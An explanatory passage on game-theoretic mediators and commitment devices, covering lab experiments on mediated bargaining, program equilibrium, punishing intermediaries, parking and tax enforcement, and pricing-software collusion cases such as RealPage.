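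A second country with high costs wants the first country to believe its costs are low, so that the first demands only 50. It has the same reason to lie to a mediator whose message could change the demand. The mediator can't help by hiding information either, because the second country already knows what it would get from war. In the model of Hörner and colleagues, a strong side's payoff from war depends on its opponent's strength, so keeping it unsure of that strength can lead it to settle.

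A mediator with independent information can still help in Fey and Ramsay's model. They mention Robert Gates, whom the United States sent to India and Pakistan during a crisis in 1990. Gates shared American intelligence and the results of war games, which indicated that neither country would gain from a war. Fey and Ramsay also reanalysed data on 688 disputes between states and found that mediators who only passed on information, without a source of their own, had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. This result fits their model, but it doesn't rule out the gains that Hörner and colleagues describe, which arise only for some combinations of strength and cost.

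The model assumes a neutral mediator whose only goal is to make peace as likely as possible. Hörner and colleagues concede that a state such as the United States is neither neutral nor powerless when it mediates, but note that single states account for less than a third of mediators. The two sides also may not want a neutral mediator of this kind. *Toward an Understanding of Optimal Mediation Choice* (Kim and Lim, 2026) reports a laboratory test of a theory that predicts a party with private information will not choose the mediator that makes peace most likely.

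### A test in the laboratory

Casella and colleagues tested the model on 144 people, mostly undergraduates in New York, in 12 sessions of 12. The probability of being strong was 1/2 in half of the sessions and 1/3 in the other half. The computer paired subjects at random each round. Subjects earned $28 on average, an amount that depended partly on their results.

Every subject played 20 rounds with direct communication and 20 with a computer mediator, in an order that varied between sessions. In direct communication, the two subjects told each other they were strong or weak, or stayed silent. Each then either demanded 30, 50 or 70 or walked out. The computer mediator received the same kinds of message in private and followed the theory's best plan. That plan was displayed on a screen in the room throughout. In another part of the experiment, subjects took turns as the mediator and followed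 no set plan.

| | Direct communication | Computer mediator | Human mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability of strength 1/2** | | | |
| Peace | 57% | 55% | 50% |
| Weak subjects who admitted it | 31% | 57% | 38% |
| **Probability of strength 1/3** | | | |
| Peace | 49% | 46% | 40% |
| Weak subjects who admitted it | 30% | 64% | 49% |

The computer mediator made weak subjects much more honest, as the theory predicts, but it did not make peace more common. With honest reports and full compliance, mediation would have produced peace 87.5% of the time in the first set of sessions and 78% in the second. Direct communication came much closer to its prediction. The simple equilibria that Casella and colleagues describe for it give peace about 59% and 44% of the time, and without a public lottery the subjects could hardly have reached the 80% calculated above.

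When the probability of strength was 1/2, the mediator's plan failed in two ways. Many weak subjects still bluffed, so the computer quit more often than it would have if everyone had been honest. Strong subjects who had reported honestly also rejected more than a third of the offers of 50, the offer that depends on hiding the opponent's strength.

That offer can easily fail because a strong side is exactly indifferent between accepting it and fighting. If one weak side in ten bluffs, a strong side offered 50 is slightly more likely to be facing a weak opponent. Its average payoff from fighting rises from 50 to about 50.3, so it should refuse. Once strong sides expect one another to refuse, accepting makes a difference only against weak opponents, whom a strong side would rather fight. Casella and colleagues prove that any amount of lying makes strong sides reject every offer of 50 in equilibrium.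 Even if everyone is honest, there is a second equilibrium in which strong sides reject the offer, and peace then holds only 56% of the time.

When the probability was 1/3, the plan hid nothing, but strong subjects often pretended to be weak and then rejected the offers they received. They lost nothing by lying, because a strong subject facing a weak opponent could get 70 either by being honest with the mediator or by lying and then fighting. Casella and colleagues suggest that some subjects may have wanted to decide for themselves whether to fight, instead of leaving it to the computer.

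Most subjects played well rather than at random. In both sets of sessions, over 90% of subjects when strong, and 64% when weak, came within 5% of the most they could have earned given how the others played. Mistakes that barely reduced a player's earnings still caused many wars, because the best plan leaves players indifferent at several points.

Casella and colleagues therefore propose testing plans that give players a definite reason to comply. In the example with a probability of 1/2, the mediator could propose 50–50 to unequal sides 30% of the time instead of 37.5%, and to two strong sides 42% of the time instead of 50%. Weak sides would strictly prefer honesty, and strong sides would strictly prefer to accept 50. If everyone complied, peace would hold 85.5% of the time instead of 87.5%. But strong sides would accept 50 only if fewer than one in eight weak sides bluffed, and in the laboratory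 about four in ten did not admit that they were weak. A plan that worked despite that much lying would lose more of the mediator's advantage over open talks.

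## A mediator that plays for those who sign up

Advice cannot produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma because whoever hears it is still free to defect. The game theorists Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a mediator that publishes a plan and then chooses actions for the players who sign up. It cannot force anyone to sign up, fine those who don't, or change the payoffs. Tennenholtz compares it to the brokers in many markets and the routers in communication networks.

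Suppose the mediator plays "cooperate" for both players if both sign, and "defect" for the signer if only one does. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, each player then has three options.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects | Column player signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Row player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Row player signs** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

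If the other player doesn't sign, signing has the same result as defecting, which is 3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. If the other player does sign, signing brings 2, defecting 1 and cooperating alone 0. Signing is therefore never worse than the alternatives. In the original game, a player could defect without affecting what the other did, but here the mediator defects on the signer's behalf if the other player stays out. To do this, the mediator needs to know only who has signed.

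In the general version, which Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, in *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, set out, the plan contains a lottery over actions for every group of players who might sign. A mediated equilibrium is a plan for which signing is each player's best choice if all the others sign. Let ψ be the lottery the mediator uses when everyone signs, and ψ₋ᵢ the one it uses for the others when player i stays out. The condition is that, for every player i and every action a,

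average of uᵢ under ψ ≥ average of uᵢ(a, b) when ψ₋ᵢ determines the others' actions b.

Every correlated equilibrium can serve as such a plan. The mediator uses the same lottery as the adviser. If someone stays out, the mediator still chooses for the others in the same way. The outsider has to act without hearing any advice, so they have even less chance of gaining than a player who hears the advice and disobeys.

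A mediator can achieve more if its play for those who sign depends on whether anyone stays out. In Aumann's example, the best advice gives the players a total of 20/3. A mediator could instead yield for both players if both sign, and dare for the signer if only one does. If both sign, each gets 4, for the maximum total of 8. A player who stays out faces an opponent who dares, and gets at most 1.

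Tewolde and colleagues had language models delegate to a mediator of this kind. They prove that it can bring about any combination of actions that every player prefers to some Nash equilibrium. If anyone stays out, the mediator can play that equilibrium for those who signed up, so the outsider can get no more than the equilibrium payoff.

### Groups that leave together

So far, only one player at a time has considered staying out. Aumann's strong equilibrium also requires that no group can change its actions together so that every member gains. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma fails this test, and few games have any outcome that passes it. A plan is a strong mediated equilibrium if everyone signing is a strong equilibrium of the enlarged game. The plan for the prisoner's dilemma qualifies, because nothing the players could do together gives both of them more than 2.

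Tennenholtz reports a general result for symmetric games, in which all players have the same actions and swapping two players' actions only swaps their payoffs. If such a game is balanced, a mediator can reach the highest possible total payoff with a plan that no group can upset. A game is balanced if the highest total can be shared so that every group gets at least what it could secure by itself. In a symmetric game, this means that no group can secure more per member than the highest total provides per player.

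The mediator uses a lottery to decide who plays which part in the best arrangement, so all players expect the same payoff. If a group stays out, the mediator uses the remaining players to hold down the group's total payoff. A theorem by John von Neumann implies that they can hold it to what the group could guarantee itself whatever the others did. The group's average is then no higher than if it had signed up, so at least one member has no reason to stay out.

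A game in which three people divide a prize by majority vote is not balanced. Any two of them can vote themselves the whole prize. Whatever division the mediator plans, the two people with the smallest shares get at most two-thirds between them, so both could gain by leaving the mediator and splitting the whole prize. The mediator couldn't punish them because it would control only the third person's vote.

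If only groups of up to k players can form, a mediator can reach the highest total in any symmetric game with a plan that no such group can upset, if the number of players is a multiple of k! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k). With an even number of players, for example, no pair can upset the plan, because all the players could divide into pairs and each pair could secure as much as any pair can alone. The best average for everyone is therefore at least as high as a pair's. With an odd number, this may fail, as it does for the three voters.

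Tennenholtz applies this to the Israeli parliament, which has 120 (5!) members, so every symmetric game among them has a plan that withstands deviations by groups of up to five. But members can't hand their votes to a mediator, so they would have to commit to voting as it instructed.

Voting among people with different preferences also shows how much harder it is to deter a group than an individual. In an example from Peleg and Procaccia's *Mediators and Truthful Voting*, five people choose among options a, b, c and d, and the option with the most votes wins. Two voters like a best. The other three like a least, and each has a different favourite among b, c and d. If everyone votes honestly, a wins with two votes. The mediator can deter a single voter from lying by threatening to cast the other four votes for that voter's worst option. But if the three who dislike a all vote for b, then b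 wins however the other two votes are cast. Peleg and Procaccia construct other voting rules under which a mediator can make honesty stable even against groups.

### Players of unequal size

In a symmetric game, the mediator can make up for an unpleasant role by giving every player an equal chance of having it. Davis and colleagues study games with unequal players, in which each player runs a job on one of several machines and the delay on a machine depends on the total size of the jobs there.

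Suppose two players each have a job of size 1 and can use either of two machines. The fast machine's delay equals its load, and the slow machine's delay is 2.1 times its load. The fast machine is the better choice whatever the other player does, so both use it and each waits 2. If they used different machines, they would wait 1 and 2.1, for a lower total. Advice can't get them to do this, but a mediator can. If both sign up, it tosses a coin to decide who gets the fast machine, so each expects to wait 1.55. If only one signs up, it puts that player's job on the fast machine, and the other player waits at least 2.

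Now suppose the two jobs have sizes 1 and 1 + √2 (about 2.41), and the slow machine's delay is 1 + 2√2 (about 3.83) times its load. The last column is the sum of the two delays, each multiplied by the size of its job.

| | Small job's delay | Large job's delay | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both on the fast machine** | 3.41 | 3.41 | 11.66 |
| **Only the large job on the fast machine** | 3.83 | 2.41 | 9.66 |
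| **Only the small job on the fast machine** | 1 | 9.24 | 23.31 |

The lowest total requires the small job to use the slow machine and wait 3.83. The small job's owner would refuse, because a player who stays out and uses the fast machine never waits more than 3.41. The mediator could offer the small job a turn alone on the fast machine, but the large job would then have to use the slow one, where it would take much longer. The mediator would have to do this about 15% of the time to persuade the small job's owner to sign, which would bring the average total back to 11.66, no better than leaving both jobs on the fast machine.

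The best total the mediator can achieve here is therefore (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.21, times the optimum. Davis and colleagues prove that this ratio is the worst case for two players when delays are proportional to load. For three or more players, they know only that the ratio never exceeds 2.618, and they have no example worse than 1.21. When delays can rise with load in any way, a mediator's worst case is as bad as that of the best Nash equilibrium.

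### Lawyers who respond to each other

Players can also make commitments through agents of their own. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that a one-sided commitment to cooperate doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because the other player still does best by defecting. The commitment has to depend on what the other player commits to.

However, conditional commitments can contradict each other. If two retailers each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) avoids this problem by having each commitment respond to the other player's commitment rather than to the resulting action.

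Their simplest example is a divorce in which the two sides have the payoffs of the standard prisoner's dilemma. Each side may hire a lawyer, and lawyers know each other's types. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. If one side doesn't hire a lawyer, the opposing lawyer can't tell beforehand how that side will behave.

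If both sides hire flexible lawyers, each gets 2. A side that switches to a tough lawyer, or to none, faces an aggressive opponent and gets at most 1. Hiring a flexible lawyer therefore has the same effect as signing up with the mediator, but the two sides don't need to share an agent.

In other games, no single combination of actions is good enough for both players. Kalai and colleagues call the next example fight-or-relinquish.

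| | Column player fights | Column player relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Row player relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting is dominant and guarantees each player 2. The total is highest when exactly one player relinquishes, but that player gets 0. In a repeated game, they could take turns and average 5 each. If they play only once, they need a shared lottery to decide who relinquishes. If each randomised separately, they would sometimes both fight or both relinquish, and they could average at most 3.125 each, by relinquishing with probability 3/8.

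A player who ran the lottery alone could cheat, so Kalai and colleagues use a jointly controlled lottery. Each player secretly picks a number between 0 and 1, and they add the numbers and drop any whole-number part. If the result is below 1/2, the row player fights and the column player relinquishes; otherwise they do the reverse. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3, which becomes 0.3, so the row player fights. As long as one player picks at random, all results are equally likely whatever the other picks, so neither can rig the lottery alone.

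Each player's full commitment consists of a joint plan, a number for the lottery and a fall-back action. If both name the same plan, their agents run the lottery and carry out the plan. Otherwise, each agent plays its player's fall-back action, which in this game is to fight. A player who names a different plan or makes no commitment therefore gets at most 2 instead of 5.

This construction proves the commitment folk theorem. In any two-player game with finitely many actions, a single set of possible commitments has equilibria that yield every feasible pair of payoffs in which each player gets at least their guaranteed payoff. The folk theorem for repeated games covers essentially the same payoffs. The result extends to more players if the punishers can coordinate their actions.

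The set of commitments must be able to describe every joint plan, but it must exclude any commitment that responds to the opponent's fall-back action. This is because in games like rock-paper-scissors, a punishment works only if the victim can't predict it. For the same reason, players must choose their fall-back actions at random.

The theorem also assumes that players know each other's payoffs. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) extends it to players who have private information and can commit to revealing it only to those who have made suitable commitments themselves. In one of the paper's examples, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors verify its strength, but the inspectors would also discover where it is vulnerable to a sneak attack. A conditional commitment lets the country admit the inspectors only if its rival has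 committed not to exploit that vulnerability.

### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can make conditional commitments without a lawyer or a mediator. In 2004 Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that receives the other program's code and then chooses an action. A simple program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both cooperate. A player who submits anything else against it gets a payoff of at most 1.

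DiGiovanni and Clifton mention the criticism that such programs cooperate only with exact copies, so two programs that differed only in the name of a variable would defect against each other. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe a program that can also cooperate with programs that aren't exact copies. It searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one, so no opponent can exploit it.

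When this program meets a copy of itself, both find a proof and cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each cooperates only if it first proves that the other will. The reasoning is related to a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. If a formal system can prove that a statement is true provided it is provable, then it can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it has a short enough proof, both searches succeed and both programs cooperate, which makes the statement true.

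A program can also simulate its opponent. Each program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action, which keeps the two from simulating each other forever. This is easy to implement, but according to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), it can't sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can. With three players, each simulation also starts almost two more on average, so the number of simulations grows exponentially.

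### Seeing commitments and keeping them

These arrangements work only if the parties can see each other's commitments. If the two divorce lawyers didn't know each other's types, one side could secretly hire a tough lawyer and get a payoff of 3 against a flexible one. Both sides would then want tough lawyers.

Duclaux and colleagues also study programs with incomplete information about their opponents, which may still cooperate to some extent. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more information increased both the amount of cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the amount that emerged when successful programs displaced others.

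Even full access to a program's code may not be enough to secure cooperation. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) gives the example of two cars at an intersection that inspect each other's programs and agree to follow a shared signal. An owner could gain by altering a car to misread the signal, even if the programs matched. *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds that someone may change a program after inspection, and that mediators may act in their own interests.

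Players must also be unable to withdraw. Once both have signed in the prisoner's dilemma, either could get 3 instead of 2 by leaving at the last moment and defecting, because the mediator would still cooperate on the other's behalf. In fight-or-relinquish, the loser of the lottery gets 0 but could get 2 by fighting. Backing out is the kind of unlisted action that Hurwicz warned about. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Group Dominant Strategies*, consider a mediator that is well placed to prevent this because it sits on a router that carries all the players' messages.

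### Old equilibria and new disagreements

Mutual defection is still a Nash equilibrium in the three-by-three game. If one player defects without signing, the other gets 1 whether it defects or signs. A mediator that sees only who has signed can't remove any Nash equilibrium of the original game. For a lone signer, it can only choose one of that player's original actions, and none of them does better than the player's equilibrium action. Duclaux and colleagues prove a similar result for programs. For example, two programs that always defect are in equilibrium.

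In the prisoner's dilemma, this bad equilibrium is fragile because signing never leaves a player worse off, so a player who sees even a small chance that the other will sign should sign too. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz show that, whatever the others do, no player or group has an alternative to signing that is better for all its members. But they also show that the prisoner's dilemma is, in a sense, the only game in which a mediator that sees only who has signed can meet this very strict standard.

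Aumann's example shows why signing can be riskier elsewhere. To discourage players from staying out, the mediator has to dare for a lone signer. If the row player stays out and dares, the column player gets 0 by signing and 1 by staying out and yielding. The old equilibrium with payoffs of 5 and 1 therefore survives, since the column player would do worse by signing. The players won't agree to sign together either, because the row player would get only 4.

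In *Implementation by Mediated Equilibrium*, Peleg and Procaccia (2007) consider the more demanding goal of designing a procedure whose equilibrium outcomes are exactly the desirable ones. They determine when a mediator can achieve this with a plan that must withstand deviations by groups, and find that some important social choice rules can be implemented this way only with a mediator. But they assume a designer who writes the rules.

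Players who all want to cooperate may still disagree about the terms. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator could always cooperate for the first player but defect for the second 40% of the time. If both sign, the first player averages 1.2 and the second 2.4. The first player would still sign, because a player who stays out gets at most 1. No other plan would make both players better off than this one does.

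With a single mediator, whoever writes the plan decides how to divide the gains. Players who make their own commitments have to settle on the same plan. Kalai and colleagues compare them to a buyer and a seller in a real estate office with many contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They expect the buyer and seller to agree on a contract if they can talk first. But the two prefer different contracts, and the theorem does not predict which one they will sign. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who each hold out for their own favourite plan get a payoff of 1 each.

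## An intermediary that can punish: the prisoner's dilemma and a parking inspector

In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator that plays for those who sign up secures cooperation by defecting whenever only one player signs. If it had to keep cooperating for the lone signer, the other player would stay out, defect and get 3. The cooperation an intermediary can sustain therefore depends on how it can react to people who stay out. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg compare two extremes, an intermediary that cannot react at all and one that can turn all the remaining players against anyone who leaves.

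### No punishment and full punishment

In both cases the intermediary has a joint plan μ, a probability distribution over combinations of actions, and plays it for everyone who signs up.

If the intermediary cannot react, a player who stays out chooses an action and faces opponents who carry on as planned. Nobody gains by staying out if, for every player and every action a′ open to that player,

Σ μ(a, b) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ μ(a, b) × u(a′, b).

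The symbols are the same as for correlated equilibrium, but both sums run over all combinations of actions. A plan that meets this condition is a coarse correlated equilibrium. *Correlated optimin* (2026) explains that the player compares following the plan with committing to a fixed action before seeing any recommendation.

If the intermediary can punish as harshly as the game allows, a player who stays out can count only on the guaranteed payoff. The plan must therefore give each player at least that much on average. Game theorists call such a plan an individually rational correlated profile. The punishments may hurt the punishers too, since the intermediary controls their actions.

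Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, and every coarse correlated equilibrium is an individually rational correlated profile. The second inclusion holds because a player who would follow the advice after hearing it would also commit to it in advance, since a player who stays out doesn't hear it. The third holds because a player who stays out does no better when opponents punish them than when opponents carry on as planned.

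Rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, shows that these sets can differ. Its only correlated equilibrium is for both players to choose at random and independently. Suppose an intermediary picks one option at random and plays it for both, so that they always tie. If the intermediary only advised the players, this plan would fail, because a player told "rock" would know that the other was about to play rock, and would play paper. But a player who stays out hears nothing and faces each option with probability 1/3, so any choice averages 0, the same as tying. The plan is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium.

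Suppose the intermediary always plays rock for one player and paper for the other, and tosses a coin to decide which. Each player averages 0, which is also the guaranteed payoff, so an intermediary with full punishing power can sustain this plan. An intermediary that cannot punish could not sustain it, because a player would do better by staying out and playing paper, which would win half the time and tie the other half.

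All of these plans give the players 0 on average, but the intermediary would become valuable if a tie gave each player 0.3. The plan that always ties would then give each player 0.3, while a player who stayed out would average only 0.1. An adviser could not make ties more common than one in three. If it tried, a player told "rock" would face rock more often than either alternative, so would gain by switching to paper. The table compares the highest total payoffs in this game, the standard prisoner's dilemma and Aumann's example.

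| | No intermediary | Advice only | Acts for players, can't punish | Acts for players, punishes fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **Aumann's example** | 6 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 8 |
| **Rock-paper-scissors with 0.3 for ties** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the first two games, an intermediary that acts for the players can achieve no more than one that only advises them, unless it can also punish. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg show that this holds whenever each player has only two actions. This is because a player who would gain by disobeying one of the two recommendations can get the same gain by staying out and always playing the other action.

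### Punishment that works some of the time

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who stays out and defects gains 1 whenever the plan would have had them cooperate, and otherwise loses nothing. So without punishment, the intermediary can sustain only a payoff of 1 for each player. With full punishment, it can sustain every feasible pair of payoffs that gives both players at least 1, which is the same four-sided region as in the folk theorem.

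Between these extremes, suppose that when one player stays out, the intermediary defects on the other's behalf with probability q, and otherwise cooperates as planned. It might, for example, sometimes fail to notice in time that a player hasn't signed. A player who stays out and defects gets 3 with probability 1 − q and 1 with probability q, so mutual cooperation is sustainable if

3(1 − q) + q ≤ 2,

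or q ≥ 1/2. This is the condition for cooperation in the repeated game, with q in place of δ. The chance of punishment within a single round does the work of future rounds, so cooperation no longer requires patience or a second meeting.

The same reasoning shows how unequal an arrangement can be. Each time a player cooperates, it lowers their own payoff by 1. A player who stays out has a probability q of losing the 2 they would have gained from the other player's cooperation. A player therefore signs up only if the plan requires them to cooperate at most 2q times as often as the other player. If q is below 1/2, each would have to cooperate less often than the other, which is impossible, so neither cooperates. Above 1/2, the intermediary can favour one player by letting them cooperate less often. The table shows how much less often if the other always cooperates.

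| Probability of punishment q | Payoff of the player who always cooperates | Payoff of the favoured player |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 2.375 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

An arrangement that leaves the first player with v requires q ≥ 1/v, which again matches the threshold for δ. So a more powerful intermediary can sustain more cooperation, but it can also sustain arrangements that are worse for one side.

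Another limit, common in research on cartels, is that the intermediary can punish only with a Nash equilibrium of the original game, so that no punisher would gain by refusing to take part. This limit makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium and holds a player to the payoff it can guarantee itself.

### Games in which the intermediary has no choice

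In some games, which Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg call enforcement games, an intermediary can't sustain anything new even with full power to punish. In such a game, one combination of actions gives a higher total payoff than any other, and each player can secure their own share of that total by taking their action in that combination, whatever the others do.

Nothing else is sustainable. If an intermediary's plan puts some probability on any other combination, the expected total is lower than the highest total, so at least one player expects less than their share. That player can secure their share alone, even if everyone else is hostile, and so has no reason to sign up.

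Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg also prove the converse, that if an intermediary with full punishing power can sustain only one outcome, the game must be an enforcement game, though the players' payoffs may need different weights before they are added up. The outcome is also stable against groups. If several players depart from it together, everyone else still gets at least their share while the total falls, so someone in the group must lose.

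The prisoner's dilemma is not an enforcement game, although defection is dominant. Mutual defection doesn't give the highest total, and a player can't secure 2 by cooperating, because the other player may defect. Suppose a court fines each defector 2 and keeps the money.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Row player defects** | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |

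Cooperation is now dominant, so an intermediary that can't punish can sustain only mutual cooperation. But a cooperator whose opponent defects still gets 0, so 0 is now the most a player can guarantee itself. An intermediary with full punishing power and its own agenda could therefore make the players take turns defecting alone, for an average payoff of only 0.5 each.

If each defector instead pays the 2 to the other player, a cooperator gets 2 whatever the other player does. The players' total payoff is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does. This is an enforcement game, so mutual cooperation is the only outcome an intermediary can sustain. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg give a general version of this correction, which compensates each player by the amount a complying player would lose from the others' departures.

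### A parking inspector who catches one driver

An enforcement game doesn't need a dominant action, and without one the necessary fine can be much smaller. In Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg's example, two drivers want to park on a circular road with m ≥ 3 locations. Each can pay the price c or park without paying and risk a fine t > c. An inspector starts at a random location, goes around the road and fines the first violator, and any other violator then drives away. A lone violator always gets the fine. If both violate at the same location, each gets it with probability 1/2.

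For a violator, the safest location is the one right after the other violator's on the inspector's route. The inspector reaches it first only by starting there, which happens with probability 1/m. Paying is a dominant action only if the parking fee c is less than the expected fine at this location, t/m, so the fine t must exceed mc. If parking costs 10 and there are ten locations, the fine must exceed 100.

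The city can make universal payment the only sustainable outcome by charging much less. Each driver can keep their cost to 10 by paying, whatever the other does. The total cost to the two drivers depends on how many pay.

| | Total cost to the drivers | With a fine of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both pay** | 2c | 20 |
| **One pays** | c + t | 35 |
| **Neither pays** | t | 25 |

If t is greater than 2c, the total cost is lowest when both pay, so this is an enforcement game and a fine of just over 20 is enough. With a fine of 25, a driver who parks just after another violator expects to lose only 2.50, so paying is not dominant. But the other violator then expects to lose 22.50 and would rather pay. If an intermediary assigned their places at random, each would expect to lose 12.50, so neither would agree to the arrangement.

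The fine can't be lower than 2c in this example. If it were 18, the drivers could avoid paying without an intermediary. Each could choose a location at random, be fined half the time and expect to lose 9. This would be a Nash equilibrium, because paying would cost 10 and no location would be safer against an opponent who chose at random. Both drivers paying would also be an equilibrium, because a lone violator always gets caught.

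The dominance threshold of mc depends on how much one violator's presence protects another from being fined, while the threshold of 2c depends only on how many violators share a fine. With n drivers and only one fine, the 2c threshold rises to nc, because the fine has to outweigh the drivers' combined savings. If the inspector could fine r of them, it would be nc/r. This approach therefore helps less in a large population, where each fine has to deter many people. The example also leaves out what the inspector costs.

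### Deciding whom to pursue first

The city could set a lower fine if the inspector announced which driver to look for first. That driver would certainly be fined for not paying, and so would pay. The other would then be the only possible violator and would pay too. Any fine above c is enough, unless the second driver can pay the first to take the fine for both.

Sychrovsky, Desai and Loebl (2023), in *Rule Enforcing Through Ordering*, apply this idea to minor traffic offences. In Prague, well over 100,000 cases lapse every year because officials run out of time to pursue them. An offender who ignores a fine faces a much larger penalty if prosecuted, but if officials choose cases at random, the risk is too small to make paying worthwhile. Sychrovsky and colleagues propose a public queue, in which officials prosecute the person nearest the front who hasn't paid. The first person in the queue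 pays, which puts the next one at the front, and so on. If nobody forgets to pay, the only equilibrium is for everyone to pay.

Forgetfulness weakens the effect, because anyone in the queue is safe if enough people ahead of them forget. Suppose officials can prosecute one person, the penalty is ten times the fine, and one offender in ten forgets. In a single round, the 22nd person has about an 11% chance that all 21 people ahead will pay. The expected penalty is then about 1.1 times the fine, so the 22nd person pays. For the 23rd, the chance is just under 10%, so the expected penalty is less than the fine and that person doesn't pay. The threat of one prosecution therefore persuades the first 22 people to pay unless they forget, whereas choosing at random among 100 offenders would persuade nobody.

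Tax offices have a similar difficulty. Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024), in *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, note that when an office can act against only a few people, both high and low rates of non-payment can be stable. Widespread non-payment makes each threat less credible, which encourages more people not to pay. Their remedy is to rank taxpayers by expected revenue per unit of collection capacity and threaten them in small batches. When people in one batch pay, the office can use the freed capacity to threaten the next. They tested this with a district of Lima on 13,432 property taxpayers. They estimate that it would raise revenue by roughly 10% for the same number of collection actions, though this figure comes from a model fitted to the data, not a direct comparison.

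### Cartels and pricing software

The drivers who avoid paying are cooperating with each other at the city's expense. The prisoner's dilemma can also describe two firms, where "cooperate" means charging a high price and "defect" means undercutting. An intermediary that can punish undercutting then makes both firms better off, while their customers pay more. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg mainly have such cases in mind. A regulator may not know what powers an intermediary has or whose interests it serves, so it may want a market in which an intermediary could sustain little such cooperation.

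RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, is a prominent recent case. The US Justice Department alleged that the software used confidential information from competing landlords and had features designed to limit rent reductions and align prices. A settlement the department proposed in November 2025 would require RealPage to remove or redesign those features, stop using competitors' confidential data to set current rents and accept a court-appointed monitor. Renters had separately sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. A federal court has approved settlements of that litigation, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026).

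A company that sells pricing software to competitors can punish them by refusing to serve them in future. *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington and Ortner, 2025) presents a model in which this threat makes firms follow the recommended prices, and it works better the more they value future profits. The company could use the threat to keep prices above the competitive level, but in the model a company that only wants to maximise its licence fees won't do so. A firm will pay no more for the software than it gains by having it, and high prices among subscribers would also benefit firms that stayed out and undercut them. The software instead recommends higher prices where demand is strong and lower prices where it is weak, with the same average price as under competition.

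This prediction depends on what the intermediary wants. Harrington and Ortner cite other models in which the intermediary works for the firms and raises average prices. They also cite evidence that pricing software in apartment rentals can harm competition and evidence that it can help. Harrington discloses past work for a defendant in a lawsuit over such software.

Software that punishes undercutting may fail to keep prices high if people can choose whether to use it. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, tested this with 300 people who played in pairs as competing firms. Each of 60 simulated buyers bought one unit from the cheaper firm at any price up to 4, or from either firm if the prices were equal. If both firms charged 4, each earned 120 a round, while a firm that undercut to 3 earned 180. The algorithm charged 4 and responded to undercutting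 by charging 1, a price that earned each firm 30 if both charged it. It then returned to 4 if the other firm had also charged 1.

Undercutting once and accepting the punishment doesn't pay if

120 + 120δ ≥ 180 + 30δ,

or δ ≥ 2/3. There was a 95% chance of another round, so the punishment was more than sufficient. When both players in a pair handed their pricing to the algorithm, the price was always 4. But after the first of five games, only about a quarter of the pairs did so. In about half of the pairs, one player delegated and the other did not, and these pairs had lower prices.

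| | Average market price in the fifth game |
|---|---|
| **No algorithm available** | 3.1 |
| **Players could delegate for the whole game** | 2.7 |
| **Players could take the algorithm's advice and override it** | 2.2 |

The algorithm raised prices in the first game when players had to delegate completely, but by the fifth game both versions had made the market more competitive. Undercutting the algorithm was a mistake in theory, so the result shows that people may not respond to a punishment as the equilibrium requires. The result may not carry over to firms with strong reasons to stay with a common supplier.

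Regulators can sometimes rely on the structure of competition instead of such mistakes. Suppose two contestants divide a prize of 1 in proportion to their efforts, and each unit of effort costs 1. In the Nash equilibrium, both put in 0.25 and keep 0.25 after costs. If an intermediary held both efforts down to 0.1, each would keep 0.4. But a contestant who didn't use the intermediary and put in 0.25 while the other stayed at 0.1 would win about 71% of the prize and keep 0.46.

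Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg prove that an intermediary without punishing power can't sustain any alternative to the equilibrium in this contest. They extend the result to any two-player contest that always awards the whole prize and has an equilibrium in which each player would strictly lose by changing their effort. With full punishing power, if one player left, the intermediary could have the other put in an effort of 1. The player who left could then get a payoff of at most about 0, so both would accept the plan with efforts of 0.1. To prevent collusion in this contest, a regulator has to take away the intermediary's power to punish or change how the contest rewards effort.

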